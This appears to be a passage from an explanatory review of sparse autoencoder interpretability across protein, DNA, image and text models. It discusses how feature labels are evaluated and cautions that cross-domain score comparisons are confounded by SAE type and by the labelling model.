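One entry was active at two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It was never active elsewhere, so its precision was 1, but it covered so few of the labelled positions that its recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou counted a region as found if the entry was active anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. Counting this way makes sense if the entry marks one part of a larger structure, but it also makes matches easier to get.

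At a threshold of 0.5, up to 2,548 SAE entries per layer matched a concept, compared with up to 46 neurons. Each layer had 32 times as many entries as neurons, so these maximums are about 25% of the entries and 14% of the neurons. The stronger evidence for the SAEs is that their entries covered 143 different concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no entry matched any of these biological concepts, although hundreds still responded to particular amino acids.

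Swiss-Prot provided labels for fewer than 20% of the entries across the layers. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 entries, using 40 proteins for each. Claude then used each description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the entry, and the median correlation with the true values was 0.72. Because Claude also received the database's written information about the proteins, the test shows that a description connects an entry to existing biological knowledge, which is easier than recognising the pattern from the letters alone.

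The Swiss-Prot database can also be wrong. In all but one of the proteins that strongly activated one SAE feature, Swiss-Prot listed a known motif, called a Nudix box, where the feature was active. Another database confirmed that the remaining protein also has the motif, so the SAE's apparent mistake was due to a label missing from Swiss-Prot.

Evo2's developers worked with Goodfire to train an SAE on the model, and used existing annotations to find out what the SAE's features represent. Some features matched the parts of a gene that encode a protein, and others matched the boundaries between the segments a cell keeps and those it removes.

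Simon and Zou consider protein features harder to evaluate than features of language or vision models, because evaluating them requires expert knowledge. Vision researchers can now use language models to describe features in text. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) artificially activates a feature while a vision encoder processes a blank white image. A language model connected to the encoder then describes the image, so the label doesn't depend on accidental similarities between example photographs.

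### The same kind of score for three kinds of data

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It adapted to images the test by Bills and co-authors, which scores a feature's label by how closely predictions based on the label correlate with the feature's activations. Software divided each image into 16 squares and captioned each one. A language model read the captions and activations for five images, suggested a concept, and predicted the feature's activation in the squares of ten other images.

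They put their result next to scores that two earlier studies had reported for text and proteins:

| SAE features | Model that wrote and tested the labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | about 0.15 |
| Photographs of birds | Gemma 4 12B | 0.35 |
| Amino acids | Claude 3.5 | about 0.63 |
| Whole proteins | Claude 3.5 | about 0.66 |

In the table, text features appear hardest to explain and protein features easiest, but the studies used different language models to write the labels and tested different networks, SAEs and features. Chiaburu and colleagues include the earlier scores as context and don't claim that the scores rank the three kinds of data.

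Their own results show how much the choice of SAE matters. They tested three types on nine combinations of vision model and image collection:

| Type of SAE | Share of entries active | Score, averaged over nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 |

The gap between the best and worst SAE types is 0.27, larger than the 0.20 gap between text and photographs in the first table, so the choice of SAE alone could account for the latter. Sparsity was also a poor guide to the score, since the type with intermediate sparsity did worst. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that how rarely a unit is active doesn't predict how well people understand it.

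The image scores are also uncertain. Even a clear feature gets a low score if the caption leaves out what the feature responds to. When 16 people tried the same task for two of the features, their scores on 14 images correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but with so few images the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

A better comparison would apply the same type of SAE and the same labelling model to BERT and to a version of ESM-2 of similar size, since both are transformers trained to predict hidden tokens. It would still favour text in one way, because the labelling model would have learned far more about English than about proteins.
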